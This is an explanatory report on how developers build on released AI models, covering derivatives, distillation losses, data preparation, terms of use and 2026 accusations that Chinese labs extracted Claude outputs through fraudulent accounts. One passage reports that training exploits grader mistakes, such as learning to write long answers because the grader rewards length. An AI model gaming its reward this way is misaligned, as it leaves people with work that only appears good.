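How far a derivative can surpass its original depends partly on what reinforcement learning does. Some researchers argue that it mainly makes a model more consistent at finding solutions it could already find occasionally. If so, the average score should rise during training, but the score for the best of several attempts should barely change. Cursor measured both scores and found that both rose, which is evidence against the strict version of the argument, at least for coding tasks. It doesn't show that K2.5 could never have found the new solutions, because a solution that turns up once in ten thousand attempts would rarely appear in a handful.

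Nvidia's pruned Llama kept nearly all of its general knowledge and improved in mathematics and on long texts. Nvidia then fine-tuned it, partly on solutions generated by DeepSeek-R1, and ran reinforcement learning. In April 2025 Artificial Analysis rated the result the most intelligent open model, ahead of R1. A derivative can therefore lead the open models for a while, although this one needed releases from two other developers.

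### What stays fixed

The tokenizer is hard to replace because every layer has learned to work with text split in one particular way. A developer can add tokens, perhaps starting each new token's embedding at the average of the embeddings for the pieces it replaces, and train until the model uses them well. Replacing the whole vocabulary would require much more retraining. A firm whose customers write in a language that the original tokenizer breaks into many small pieces will usually accept the extra computation.

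The design is more flexible, as Puzzle shows, but each change costs retraining. Nvidia also considered other kinds of attention for its Llama models and found that removing attention or narrowing the feed-forward networks gave better savings. Cursor kept the compressed attention that K2.5 inherited from DeepSeek and had to make its training software fit. Its engineers helped to write fast training code for attention heads with 192 numbers in each query and key and 128 in each value, known as the "DeepSeek shapes". (The 192 is 128 plus the 64 position numbers in V3's configuration.)

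Developers who continue training a released model may even choose their optimizer to match the one used in its pretraining. Prime Intellect used the Muon optimizer throughout, and Senghaas and colleagues cite evidence that Muon works best for models that were also pretrained with it. K2's MuonClip is a variant of Muon, but Cursor trained Composer 2 with a different optimizer, AdamW. It then switched to Muon for the continued pretraining of Composer 2.5, according to *Introducing Composer 2.5*.

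The original training data also continue to influence the model after further training. A developer can make a false belief or an unwanted habit rarer, but it doesn't know which texts caused the problem or what else depends on them. It also has to choose a base model without seeing the data. Cursor compared candidates on their coding knowledge, how well they predicted its own codebase, how well they kept track of changing information, and how efficiently they would run.

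Training on new material can also damage old skills. Every update changes weights that the model uses for many purposes, and training only on code does nothing to preserve its knowledge of medicine or French. Developers usually guard against this by mixing in text like the original data. The original developer has that data, but an outsider has to put together a substitute. Nvidia had one because it pretrains its own models, and its derivative lost only half a point on MMLU. INTELLECT-3's broad fine-tuning data also seem to have protected it. Cursor reports only coding scores for Composer 2, which would not show losses elsewhere. Such losses may not matter to a coding company, but they would be a problem for a firm that wants a general model.

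### Do derivatives prepare a firm for pretraining?

If firms learn to build models by making derivatives, they should go on to pretrain their own and use what they learned. Nvidia has pretrained the Nemotron 3 family from scratch since releasing Llama-Nemotron, a derivative, in 2025, but this is weak evidence because it could already pretrain large models. Its earlier pretraining work also improved the derivative. Nvidia used one of its own models, with 340 billion parameters, to help write Llama-Nemotron's science questions, and took the 88 billion tokens for continued pretraining from the dataset for another, Nemotron-H.

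The Nemotron 3 design doesn't come from Llama either. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the smallest model extends Nemotron-H, which combines attention with Mamba layers that keep a fixed-size summary of earlier text. Nvidia replaced Nemotron-H's feed-forward networks with many small experts plus shared ones. It credits that idea to a 2024 paper by DeepSeek researchers, so it didn't need DeepSeek's weights to adopt this part of the design.

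Nvidia's later models required work that a company can skip when it starts from released weights. Nvidia pretrained the 120-billion-parameter Super on 25 trillion tokens, according to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), which takes about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations with 12 billion active parameters. It used a new kind of expert layer and a four-bit number format that no earlier model in the family had used for pretraining. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) covers the data, settings and instabilities in the training run for the 550-billion-parameter Ultra. Meta had already dealt with these parts of pretraining when Nvidia started from Llama.

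Nvidia developed its Puzzle method on Meta's Llama models, as *Puzzle* (2024) describes, and carried it over to its own Super model in July 2026. *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (2026) explains that Nvidia shrank the expert layers by different amounts, depending on how much each contributes to accuracy, and left attention unchanged because Super's cache was already small. The method Nvidia learned on Meta's weights now makes its own models cheaper to run, but Nvidia applies it after pretraining is finished.

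Cursor is a better test, because its earlier Composer models used open-weight bases. According to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform*, its co-founder announced in June 2026 a model trained from scratch with SpaceX, as large as the leading closed models and with ten to twenty times the compute of earlier Cursor models. This was very probably Grok 4.5, which Cursor and SpaceX's AI division, SpaceXAI, released on 8 July, less than four months after Composer 2.

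Cursor contributed data, training environments and experience to the new model. In *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor says training included trillions of tokens of data on how people and AI agents work in its editor. It also used its previous model to build practice environments for reinforcement learning, some of which would have taken hundreds of engineers months. Its work on Kimi had also taught it about training at this scale. For example, a faster but less exact method of division in a four-bit format made reinforcement learning collapse after about a hundred steps. Cursor had also tried DAPO's remedy of excluding cut-off answers, but dropped it after seeing no benefit in small tests.

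Cursor had gained less practice at assembling data for a general model from its work on Composer. Grok 4.5 needed a much wider mixture, including research papers, science problems and other knowledge work. An old copy of Cursor's codebase accidentally got into the training data, giving the model an unfair advantage on CursorBench. Cursor says it doesn't know how much this affected the scores, and it has removed the copy from the data for future models.

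SpaceXAI also helped Cursor learn to pretrain. It had already trained several generations of Grok and owned the Colossus 2 data centre, which Cursor says has the computing power of a million Nvidia H100 processors. SpaceX bought Cursor for $60 billion, and Cursor said the deal gave it access to the world's largest fleet of processors, according to Engadget's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*. Neither company has published a comparison that separates Cursor's contribution from SpaceXAI's.

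The partnership has produced strong models since. In November 2026 Cursor listed Grok 4.7, which has a new and larger base, at 46.3% on a later version of CursorBench, compared with 41.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. These are Cursor's own figures, on the kind of work it knows best. They suggest that experience with derivative models is valuable to a team that also has pretraining expertise and enough processors. They don't show that Cursor could have reached this level from Kimi's weights without that expertise and hardware.

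## Using a released model to teach and to prepare data

Distillation means training one model (the student) on what another (the teacher) writes or predicts. A firm that uses a released model as the teacher can start the student from fresh weights and a design of its own, whereas a firm that continues training the released model keeps its tokenizer and most of its weights.

### Answers and probabilities

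The simplest kind of distillation needs only the teacher's text output. The firm gives the teacher questions, collects its answers, discards the bad ones and trains the student to predict the rest token by token, as it would with text written by people.

A firm that has the teacher's weights can also use its logits, the scores that the teacher gives every possible next token. These convert into probabilities, and training then reduces a weighted sum of two errors:

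loss = (1 − λ) × cross-entropy + λ × KL(teacher ‖ student)

Cross-entropy is the ordinary training error: the negative logarithm of the probability the student gave to the actual next token. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they match. λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much each error counts.

Suppose the text is "She poured the tea into the", the next word is "cup", and the vocabulary has only three tokens:

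| | cup | mug | hat | Cross-entropy | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | | |
| Student A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Student B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.22 |

Both students gave "cup" a probability of 0.6, so their cross-entropy is the same, −ln 0.6 = 0.51. But student B gave "mug" 0.1 and "hat" 0.3, while the teacher gave them 0.3 and 0.1, so B's KL divergence is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3) = 0.33 − 0.11 = 0.22. With λ = 0.5, the total loss is 0.26 for A and 0.37 for B. Training on the single word "cup" would push B to lower both alternatives, while training on the teacher's probabilities pushes it to raise "mug" and lower "hat".

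A firm with access only to text could learn the same thing by asking repeatedly, since about 30% of the answers would be "mug". But estimating a probability of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.01 takes roughly 900 samples, and the firm would need that many at every position in every text. In practice, the firm trains the student on only one or a few answers.

### What the weights make easier

A paid API normally returns text and at most the probabilities of a few likely tokens. The provider can also change the model, raise the price or close the account. A firm that has the weights can run the teacher model on any text, including its own pretraining data, and see the probability of every possible next token.

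Developers who run an open-weight teacher model on their own machines can also see its full reasoning, which closed developers increasingly hide. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that Claude now summarises its internal reasoning before responding, partly to make its transcripts less useful for training other models.

Using the teacher's probabilities takes extra computing, though. Running a model on a token takes about a third of the computing that training it on that token does, so a teacher with as many active parameters as the student adds about a third to the total. Storage is a bigger problem if a firm saves the probabilities in advance. With a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, each position takes 320 kilobytes, so a trillion tokens would take 320 petabytes. The firm would have to save probabilities for only the most likely tokens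 or run the teacher alongside the student.

Differing tokenizers are a bigger obstacle. If the teacher splits "unhelpful" into "un" and "helpful" while the student splits it into "unhelp" and "ful", the teacher's probabilities after "un" have no counterpart in the student. The firm can multiply the teacher's probabilities to get one for the whole word and compare the models where their token boundaries match, but it loses much of the information about alternatives. It can also adopt the teacher's tokenizer if it decides to before pretraining.

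Nvidia didn't have this problem when it trained its pruned Llama to match the original's predictions, because pruning doesn't change the tokenizer. Training on text written by the teacher avoids the problem too, since each student can split the text with its own tokenizer.

### R1 as a teacher

DeepSeek used text to distill R1 into six smaller Qwen and Llama models. It fine-tuned them on the roughly 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1, without reinforcement learning. The distilled model based on Qwen2.5-32B scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while the same base trained with reinforcement learning instead scored 47.0%. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the distilled model did significantly better on every benchmark in the comparison, and that reinforcement learning alone only brought the base to the level of QwQ-32B-Preview, an earlier reasoning model from Alibaba.

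DAPO later reached 50% from that base, which still leaves a gap of more than 22 points. The comparison leaves out the cost of making R1, but a rival that downloads R1 doesn't have to pay it. The omission would be serious if DeepSeek were claiming that distillation is cheaper overall.

The student scored almost as high as R1, which got 79.8%, with about a twentieth of the parameters. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that exceeding the limits of human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

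DeepSeek also ran a separate reinforcement learning experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B. It chose that model because Alibaba had released it in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model, so its training data couldn't contain a reasoning model's worked solutions. A developer that collects web text today can't assume the same of its data, because people post so many model answers online. It probably distils other companies' models a little without meaning to.

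### When a teacher stops helping

The R1 experiment concerns fine-tuning. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) covers distillation during pretraining, which is closer to what the developer of a successor would do. The team, from Apple and Oxford, trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities (λ = 1), after the team found that this worked about as well as the best mixture of the two errors.

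For ordinary training, the researchers describe a model's error with this formula:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The other letters are constants fitted to the experiments. As parameters or tokens increase, each further addition reduces the error by less.

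With distillation, the student's error also depends on the teacher's error, but on nothing else about the teacher. A large teacher with little training and a smaller one with more training are equally useful if they predict text equally well.

"Distillation Scaling Laws" found that distillation produces a better student than ordinary training for the same amount of computing, but only up to a limit that grows with the student's size. With enough data or computing for both methods, distillation can't reach a lower error than ordinary training. A firm that would have to train a teacher just to produce one student should train the student normally instead.

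A weight release removes that last objection, because the teacher already exists. The limit on computing remains, and it matters more to a frontier developer than to a firm that wants a small, cheap model. If a developer plans to train on 15 trillion tokens or more, the teacher may help mostly early on. Busbridge and colleagues stopped far short of that scale, so their formula is only a rough guide to it. They also measured how well models predict English web text, which tells us little about how well models learn to solve problems from worked solutions.

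A stronger teacher can also make the student worse, which researchers call the capacity gap. In one set of experiments, students improved as their teachers did, then stopped improving and eventually got worse as the teachers kept improving. A better teacher's predictions are harder for a limited student to match, and the KL divergence between the two kept growing in these experiments.

*Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* proposed in 2023 that every student size has one best teacher size, and tested the idea by pruning small models to make students and distilling the originals into them. Busbridge and colleagues later found that what matters is how much better the teacher can learn than the student, which depends on training as well as size. This gap is a practical problem for someone distilling Kimi K3 into a phone-sized model, but less of a concern for a firm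 whose student is about as large as the teacher.

Even within pretraining, developers have had mixed results with distillation. Busbridge and colleagues cite Google's Gemma, Nvidia's Minitron and Apple's own models as successes, but also a 2024 study in which distillation did worse than ordinary training. Differences in the amount of computing used could explain some of the disagreement.

### Preparing data for another model

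A released model can also help make training data without the new model having to imitate it. Developers use models to filter and rewrite text, invent problems and grade answers. These methods work with any design or tokenizer the new model uses, so they can help build a successor.

Using a released model to filter data is useful because releases leave out the developer's own filters. For example, a firm can ask a strong model to rate how useful each web page would be for learning mathematics, then keep the best pages. Rating every page this way would take a lot of computation. A model with 32 billion active parameters, like Moonshot's Kimi K2, would need about 10²⁴ operations to process K2's 15.5 trillion training tokens, a third of what K2's pretraining took. Instead, the firm can have the strong model grade a sample, train a small classifier on the grades and run the classifier on the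 rest. This gives the firm its own filter, though it still doesn't know how Moonshot filtered its data.

Rewriting turns existing material into a more useful form. ByteDance did this with competition problems and DeepSeek with R1-Zero's solutions. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described a similar process for other languages, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. They generated material with OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o, then refined and scored it before training small Qwen models. Earlier, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another model translate them, producing 10,750 training examples in two languages. Most described cases of rewriting used closed models, but the methods would work just as well with a downloaded one.

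Developers often combine several sources when they use models to write problems. For Llama-Nemotron, Nvidia used science questions from one of its own models and worked solutions from R1. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for groups of AI agents working together on programming problems, then trained a smaller model on the plans to organise such work.

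Graders extend reinforcement learning to tasks without an automatic check, such as writing a report. A developer can give the grader a rubric of five yes-or-no criteria and use the fraction met as the reward. If four answers to the same request get 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.141. GRPO then gives the best answer an advantage of 1.41, the worst −1.41 and the middle two zero. The model can therefore improve at writing reports without anyone supplying a correct one.

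Training can exploit the grader's mistakes, as DeepSeek found when it tried to score individual reasoning steps. If a grader gives high marks to long answers, the student will learn to write long answers. Having the grader's weights helps because a firm can run the grader as often as it needs (ByteDance's DAPO scored 8,192 answers in every round of training) and fine-tune it when it finds a flaw.

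### Can the student become stronger than its teacher?

A student model can outperform its teacher if the firm adds something that the teacher's raw answers don't contain. The easiest thing to add is a check on whether each answer is correct. Suppose a teacher solves a hard problem in 30% of its attempts. If it tries 16 times, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.7¹⁶, or 99.7%. A student that trains only on the correct answers can become more reliable than the teacher. This works less well on problems that the teacher rarely solves. At a success rate of 1%, 16 attempts produce a correct answer only 15% of the time, and a problem that the teacher never solves produces no correct answers to train on.

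Judging an answer is also often easier than writing one. A model that can't write an excellent report may still distinguish a report that answers the question from one that doesn't, so a grader can improve a student model that already writes better than the grader does. How much a weaker grader can help probably varies a lot between subjects.

A student can do better than its teacher even without any selection. In some of Busbridge and colleagues' small-scale experiments, students predicted text better than the teachers whose probabilities they had learned from. Llama-Nemotron Ultra is a larger example, since it learned partly from R1's solutions and then rated above R1. But its strong Llama base and Nvidia's own reinforcement learning make it hard to tell how much R1 contributed.

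Lambert, who helped build OLMo, doubts that distillation can take a firm to the frontier. According to Punto Informatico's *Kimi K3 ha distillato Claude Fable?*, he argues that distillation mostly passes on a model's style and that the most advanced abilities need large-scale reinforcement learning. If distillation were enough, he says, anyone could match Kimi K3 by distilling it, but nobody has.

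The R1 experiment shows that "mostly style" is too strong for small models, because imitation scored 25 points higher than reinforcement learning on competition mathematics, and that gain isn't a matter of style. But the result fits the rest of Lambert's argument, since the small student still ended up below the much stronger model it imitated. A firm that wants to pass the teacher has to do its own reinforcement learning, though imitation may give it a better starting point.

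### Permission to train on outputs

OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic forbids training competing systems without its permission, The Straits Times reports. Liu (2026), in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, says that most leading closed providers have such bans. These bans are contract terms, and someone who finds or buys a transcript may never have agreed to them. Copyright may not prevent that person from training on it either. AI experts who objected to the charge of theft pointed out that a model's output isn't copyrighted, according to Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

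Open-weight licences are often more generous. DeepSeek released R1 under the permissive MIT licence and expressly allowed distillation. Meta's early Llama licences forbade using the output to improve other language models. Since Llama 3.1, Meta has allowed this, but a developer that distributes the resulting model must begin its name with "Llama". A firm that distils R1 therefore faces much less legal risk than one that distils GPT or Claude.

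Developers don't always follow closed providers' terms. According to Punto Informatico, Elon Musk testified that SpaceXAI had distilled OpenAI's models while developing Grok, and called the practice common in the industry.

### The accusations over Claude

Almost all the public argument about distillation in 2026 has been about Chinese developers using closed American models. In February, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American labs' capabilities. Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic called distillation a legitimate method but objected to the deception and the breach of its terms.

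MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of those exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000, according to *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* in Tom's Hardware. DeepSeek's exchanges allegedly included rubric-based grading, so Claude may have served as a judge as well as a source of answers. MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

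Anthropic made much larger claims in September, against seven Chinese developers. It gave these counts for five of them:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Alleged use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | reasoning transcripts to fine-tune Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | saved answers and reasoning from customer requests secretly forwarded to Claude |
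| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | much the same as Moonshot |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | cleaning reasoning transcripts, grading answers, filtering data, writing tasks |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | replaying its own users' coding sessions to make training data |

The other two were SenseTime, which allegedly bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax, which allegedly collected them by running a resale service through a shell company. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that two days before Anthropic published these allegations, the FBI and two other US agencies accused six named Chinese firms of systematically mining American models since 2024. Just Security, an American legal and policy website, has also concluded that China's efficiency gains did not come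 from engineering alone.

The evidence so far comes from Anthropic, which can see its own traffic and says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, and outsiders can't check its records. The traffic also doesn't show how much the answers improved anyone's model.

The accused companies have said little in detail. DeepSeek had not commented publicly on OpenAI's charges when Liu wrote in February, and Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Chinese newspaper Global Times in June. Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, told the newspaper that the claims against Alibaba were an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and that distillation was a standard compression technique (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). He is right about the technique,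 but that doesn't address the alleged fake accounts.

The most specific accusation, about Kimi K3, is also the weakest. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot denied it, according to GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026). Fable 5 had become publicly available only on 1 July, about two weeks before K3 came out. Shen reports that Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, wrote sarcastically, "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS." Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, also thought two weeks was too short to collect the data, train the model and release it.

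Moonshot might have had time for a short final round of fine-tuning, but that wouldn't explain most of K3's ability. Kratsios published no evidence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in Chinese systems, but his department didn't explain what they were, according to Dir.bg's *Разследване*.

Older Claude models are a much more plausible source. Anthropic's September account of Moonshot's campaign mentions Anthropic's Opus models but not Fable. A screenshot also circulated of Moonshot's K3 identifying itself as Claude, and an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety research organisation Redwood Research, found that it did so in a significant share of its answers.

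Those answers have at least two other explanations. K3 may have picked up the name from Claude transcripts on the web. If Moonshot was forwarding some customers' requests to Claude, as Anthropic says, some of the answers may have come from Claude. Anyone can now rule out the second explanation by asking a copy of K3 running on their own hardware.

If each of Moonshot's 23 million exchanges had 2,000 tokens (a guess), they would total 46 billion tokens, or 0.3% of what Moonshot used to pretrain K2. That's far too little to replace pretraining. But 23 million exchanges is nearly 30 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to distil R1, so distilling from them could matter a lot in post-training. However, many of the exchanges may have been single steps in longer tasks, or of no use for training, and Moonshot would have collected some of them too late for K3.

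US officials believe distillation on this scale is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, according to a US official cited by The Straits Times. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters, the paper's source, that it was only one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Their account fits better with what Chinese developers have published, such as compressed attention and MuonClip, which nobody could have copied from Claude's answers.

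If even part of Anthropic's account is true, rivals can imitate a model whose weights they have never had. It also suggests that the available open-weight models weren't a good enough substitute for Claude. Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot can download one another's models and DeepSeek's for free, with full reasoning and every output probability. If they evaded bans to use Claude instead, they probably thought a stronger teacher was worth the extra trouble.

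The delay to Zhipu's next large model, GLM-5.5, is some indirect evidence for this. Zhipu had planned to release the model, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites one person familiar with the matter, who blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. The source is anonymous, and large training runs are often late for other reasons. But if the source is right, Zhipu was relying on closed models for something it couldn't get from K3, which is about the same size and had been free to download since July.

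## What technical reports and code add to the weights

Much of what rivals have borrowed came from papers. DeepSeek published its work on compressed attention and GRPO before it released V3 or R1, and outside teams rebuilt R1's training method without using its weights. But developers usually publish papers and weights together, so it's hard to tell which helped. It's easier to tell when a developer releases only one of them.

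### Releases with and without documents

Some developers publish weights with little explanation, while a few explain their models in detail but release few of the weights. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) describes 64 small models he trained at Meta. He published the recipes, code and results for all of them, but the weights for only 16. The other 48 are linear models, which keep a fixed-size summary of earlier text instead of a growing cache.

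| Release | Weights | Account of training | Training code | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | yes | almost none | no | no |
| gpt-oss | yes | brief | no | no |
| DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 | yes | detailed | some components | no |
| 48 linear models | no | detailed | yes | yes |
| OLMo 3, Marin, SmolLM3 | yes | detailed | yes | yes |

Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok-1 in March 2024 with code for running it and almost no information about its training. A rival could study the design but not much else. The company's later Grok 2 is second from last in the August 2026 list of Blankvoort and Dingemanse's index, which appears to run from most to least open. (The index is only a rough guide to what a rival can learn. It lists gpt-oss above Kimi K2.5, although Moonshot has published far more about training, probably because it also scores things like licences and ease of access.)

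OpenAI wrote little about how it trained gpt-oss, but the release still seems to have helped DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-V4* credits OpenAI's 2025 work for attention sinks and clamping. That work is very probably gpt-oss, whose code includes both.

An attention sink lets a head give almost no weight to any token. Attention weights normally add up to 1, so even when no token is useful, the weight has to go somewhere, often to the first token. A sink adds a learned score that counts only in the denominator when the weights are calculated. If two tokens each have a score of 0 and the sink has a score of 2, each token gets a weight of 1/(1 + 1 + e²), or about 0.11, instead of 0.5.

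DeepSeek's training runs had sudden jumps in error, which always coincided with extreme values in the expert layers. Clamping removed those extremes by limiting the values inside each expert, in V4's case to at most 10.

gpt-oss uses sinks and clamping every time it runs, so OpenAI couldn't release working code without including them. Techniques used only in training don't have to appear in that code.

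### How Moonshot controlled K2's attention scores

Moonshot developed one such technique for Kimi K2 because of a problem with its optimizer, Muon. The more common optimizer, AdamW, scales the adjustment to each weight separately, while Muon treats a whole matrix of weights as a unit. A matrix stretches its input more in some directions than in others, and a typical AdamW update acts mainly in a few directions. Muon makes the update equally strong in every direction. In Moonshot's earlier experiments, Muon produced considerably better models than AdamW with the same amount of computing.

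But when Moonshot tried plain Muon on a 53-billion-parameter model, the largest attention scores quickly passed 1,000. A head computes a score by multiplying a query by a key:

score = q · k / √d

Here d is the number of values in each. The head then weights each token in proportion to e^score. Two tokens with scores of 5 and 4.5 get weights of 62% and 38%. If both scores become 200 times larger, reaching 1,000 and 900, the second token's weight falls to practically zero. According to *Kimi K2*, scores this large usually cause sudden jumps in error, and some training runs never recover.

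Moonshot hypothesizes that a Muon update is more likely to push in a direction that the weights already stretch strongly, which makes them stretch it further. Attention scores depend on the product of the query and key weights, so if each grows tenfold, the score grows a hundredfold.

The two usual remedies didn't suit K2. Capping the scores directly still lets the weights that produce them keep growing. Normalizing the queries and keys requires each head's full keys, which the compressed attention K2 took from DeepSeek avoids constructing when the model runs.

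Moonshot therefore shrank the weights themselves, using a method it calls QK-Clip. After each Muon update, the training software checks the largest score S that each head produced on that batch. If S is above a threshold of 100, it computes γ = 100/S and multiplies both the head's query weights and its key weights by √γ. For a head that reached 400, γ is 0.25 and √γ is 0.5, so halving both sets of weights brings the same score down to 400 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 100.

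Compressed attention needs one exception. All the heads in a layer share the part of the key that carries position, so shrinking it would also disturb heads that have no problem. Moonshot leaves that part unchanged and multiplies the matching part of the query by the full γ, here 0.25.

Moonshot calls the combination of Muon and this clipping MuonClip, and used it to pretrain K2 without a jump in error. It also trained two 3-billion-parameter models, one with plain Muon and one with MuonClip at a much stricter threshold of 30, and found almost no difference in error. The report therefore gives rivals the threshold, the exception and evidence that clipping does little harm.

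K2's finished weights contain no record of the clipping. About 13% of the attention heads exceeded the threshold at least once in the first 70,000 steps, but none did afterwards. At 67 million tokens per step, 15.5 trillion tokens take about 231,000 steps, so the clipping had no effect for the last 70% of the run. A weight that the software once shrank looks like any other, and an outsider who measured K2's attention scores would presumably find no sign of the problem.

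Large scores in a finished model aren't a reliable sign of trouble either. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) measured scores of up to about 4,800 in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 26 to 28 heads above 100. These heads direct their attention to an unimportant token, as heads without a sink often do, and the model works normally. A checkpoint from early in K2's run would have been a better clue, because its largest scores would have been very close to 100, but Moonshot published only the base model and the finished chat model.

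### Who adopted the fix

*Motif 3* (2026), a report on another model trained mainly with Muon, describes using QK-Clip with Moonshot's threshold of 100. The developers raised this to 200 for training on texts of 256,000 tokens. They had to adapt the method to the shared keys of grouped-query attention, and they apply it only every ten steps. Fast attention software never stores the full set of scores, but it already tracks the highest one in each row, so they use those to find the largest score with little extra computation.

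Nvidia has built MuonClip into the training libraries that many developers use, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). Those developers can get the fix without writing it themselves.

DeepSeek adopted Muon for V4 but didn't need the clipping. V4's new attention design lets DeepSeek normalize the queries and the stored entries directly, which keeps the attention scores from growing. DeepSeek borrowed Moonshot's way of rescaling Muon's updates so that learning rates chosen for AdamW still work, but used a factor of 0.18 instead of 0.2. Moonshot had built K2 on DeepSeek's design, so by 2026 each company was using the other's published work.

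Developers have since refined Muon. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) splits the query and key weights by head before applying Muon, so that each head gets its own evened-out update. DeepSeek found that this works better than treating all the heads as one matrix, and says that two competing labs confirmed the advantage with GLM-5 and Kimi K3.

QK-Clip may not stabilize every run. *Musec* (2026) tested it on three small models at increasingly high learning rates. At the highest rate, plain Muon failed on all three models, while MuonClip failed on two and did much worse on the third than at lower rates. The paper proposes a competing method and tests extreme learning rates, so it's weak evidence about runs like K2's. Still, a firm that copies the threshold should keep monitoring its own attention scores.

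### What the DeepSeek-V4 report contains

QK-Clip is unusually easy to copy from a report because a few lines describe it completely. The table sorts the pretraining details in the V4 report by how much a competent team could do with them.

| Subject | Enough to repeat | Named without detail | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | dimensions, attention formulas, code for running the model | | |
| Optimizer | full algorithm and settings | faster and steadier training than before | measurements behind that claim |
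| Schedule | learning rates, largest batch size, order of text lengths | growth of the batch size, start of each longer text length | rejected schedules |
| Jumps in error | clamping limits, general procedure for the router | how the software detects a jump | number and timing of the jumps |
| Data | total tokens, size of the vocabulary | filters, long documents, coding data | sources, proportions, filter rules |

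DeepSeek gives precise settings for its optimizer, Muon, including all the coefficients for the ten-step approximate calculation that evens out each update. It also gives both models' learning rates. For the smaller model, V4-Flash, the rate rises to 0.00027 over the first 2,000 training steps, stays there for most of the run, and falls to a tenth of that near the end. A team with its own data could start a similar run from these numbers.

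The report is less complete on DeepSeek's second remedy for the jumps in error. DeepSeek found that the router seemed to make extreme values worse, so it let the router choose experts using slightly older weights than the rest of the network. When the software detects a jump, it returns to a slightly earlier point in training and temporarily uses the older weights for routing. Training takes about 20% longer while this is active.

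DeepSeek doesn't specify how much older the weights were, what counted as a jump or how long the special mode lasted. A competent team could find workable values, but it might need expensive experiments on a model large enough to have the same problem. DeepSeek also admits it doesn't fully understand why either remedy works, so a team with a different design can't be sure they will help.

Reports can also explain choices that a configuration file only records. K2's configuration shows more experts than V3's and half as many attention heads, 64 instead of 128. Moonshot published the experiments behind both changes. Using one expert in eight took 1.69 times as much computing to reach the same error as using one in 48. Doubling the heads reduced the error by only 0.5% to 1.2%, and would have required 83% more computing to run the model on a text of 128,000 tokens. Another firm can use these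 results to make its own trade-off, particularly if its customers don't use such long texts.

### What reports leave out about data

DeepSeek describes V4's more than 32 trillion tokens of pretraining data in two paragraphs. It removed mass-produced and templated web pages and built a larger multilingual collection. It also looked for long documents such as scientific papers and, during mid-training, added data from multi-step tasks to improve coding. The second paragraph mostly covers how DeepSeek split the text and packed it into sequences.

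A rival can learn from this what DeepSeek considered important, but can't rebuild the data. Nearly every developer tries to remove junk from web pages, but it's hard to decide how strict to make the filter, because a stricter one removes more useful pages along with the junk. DeepSeek doesn't say how its filter recognizes a templated page, how much text it removed, or how changing its strictness affected a model's scores.

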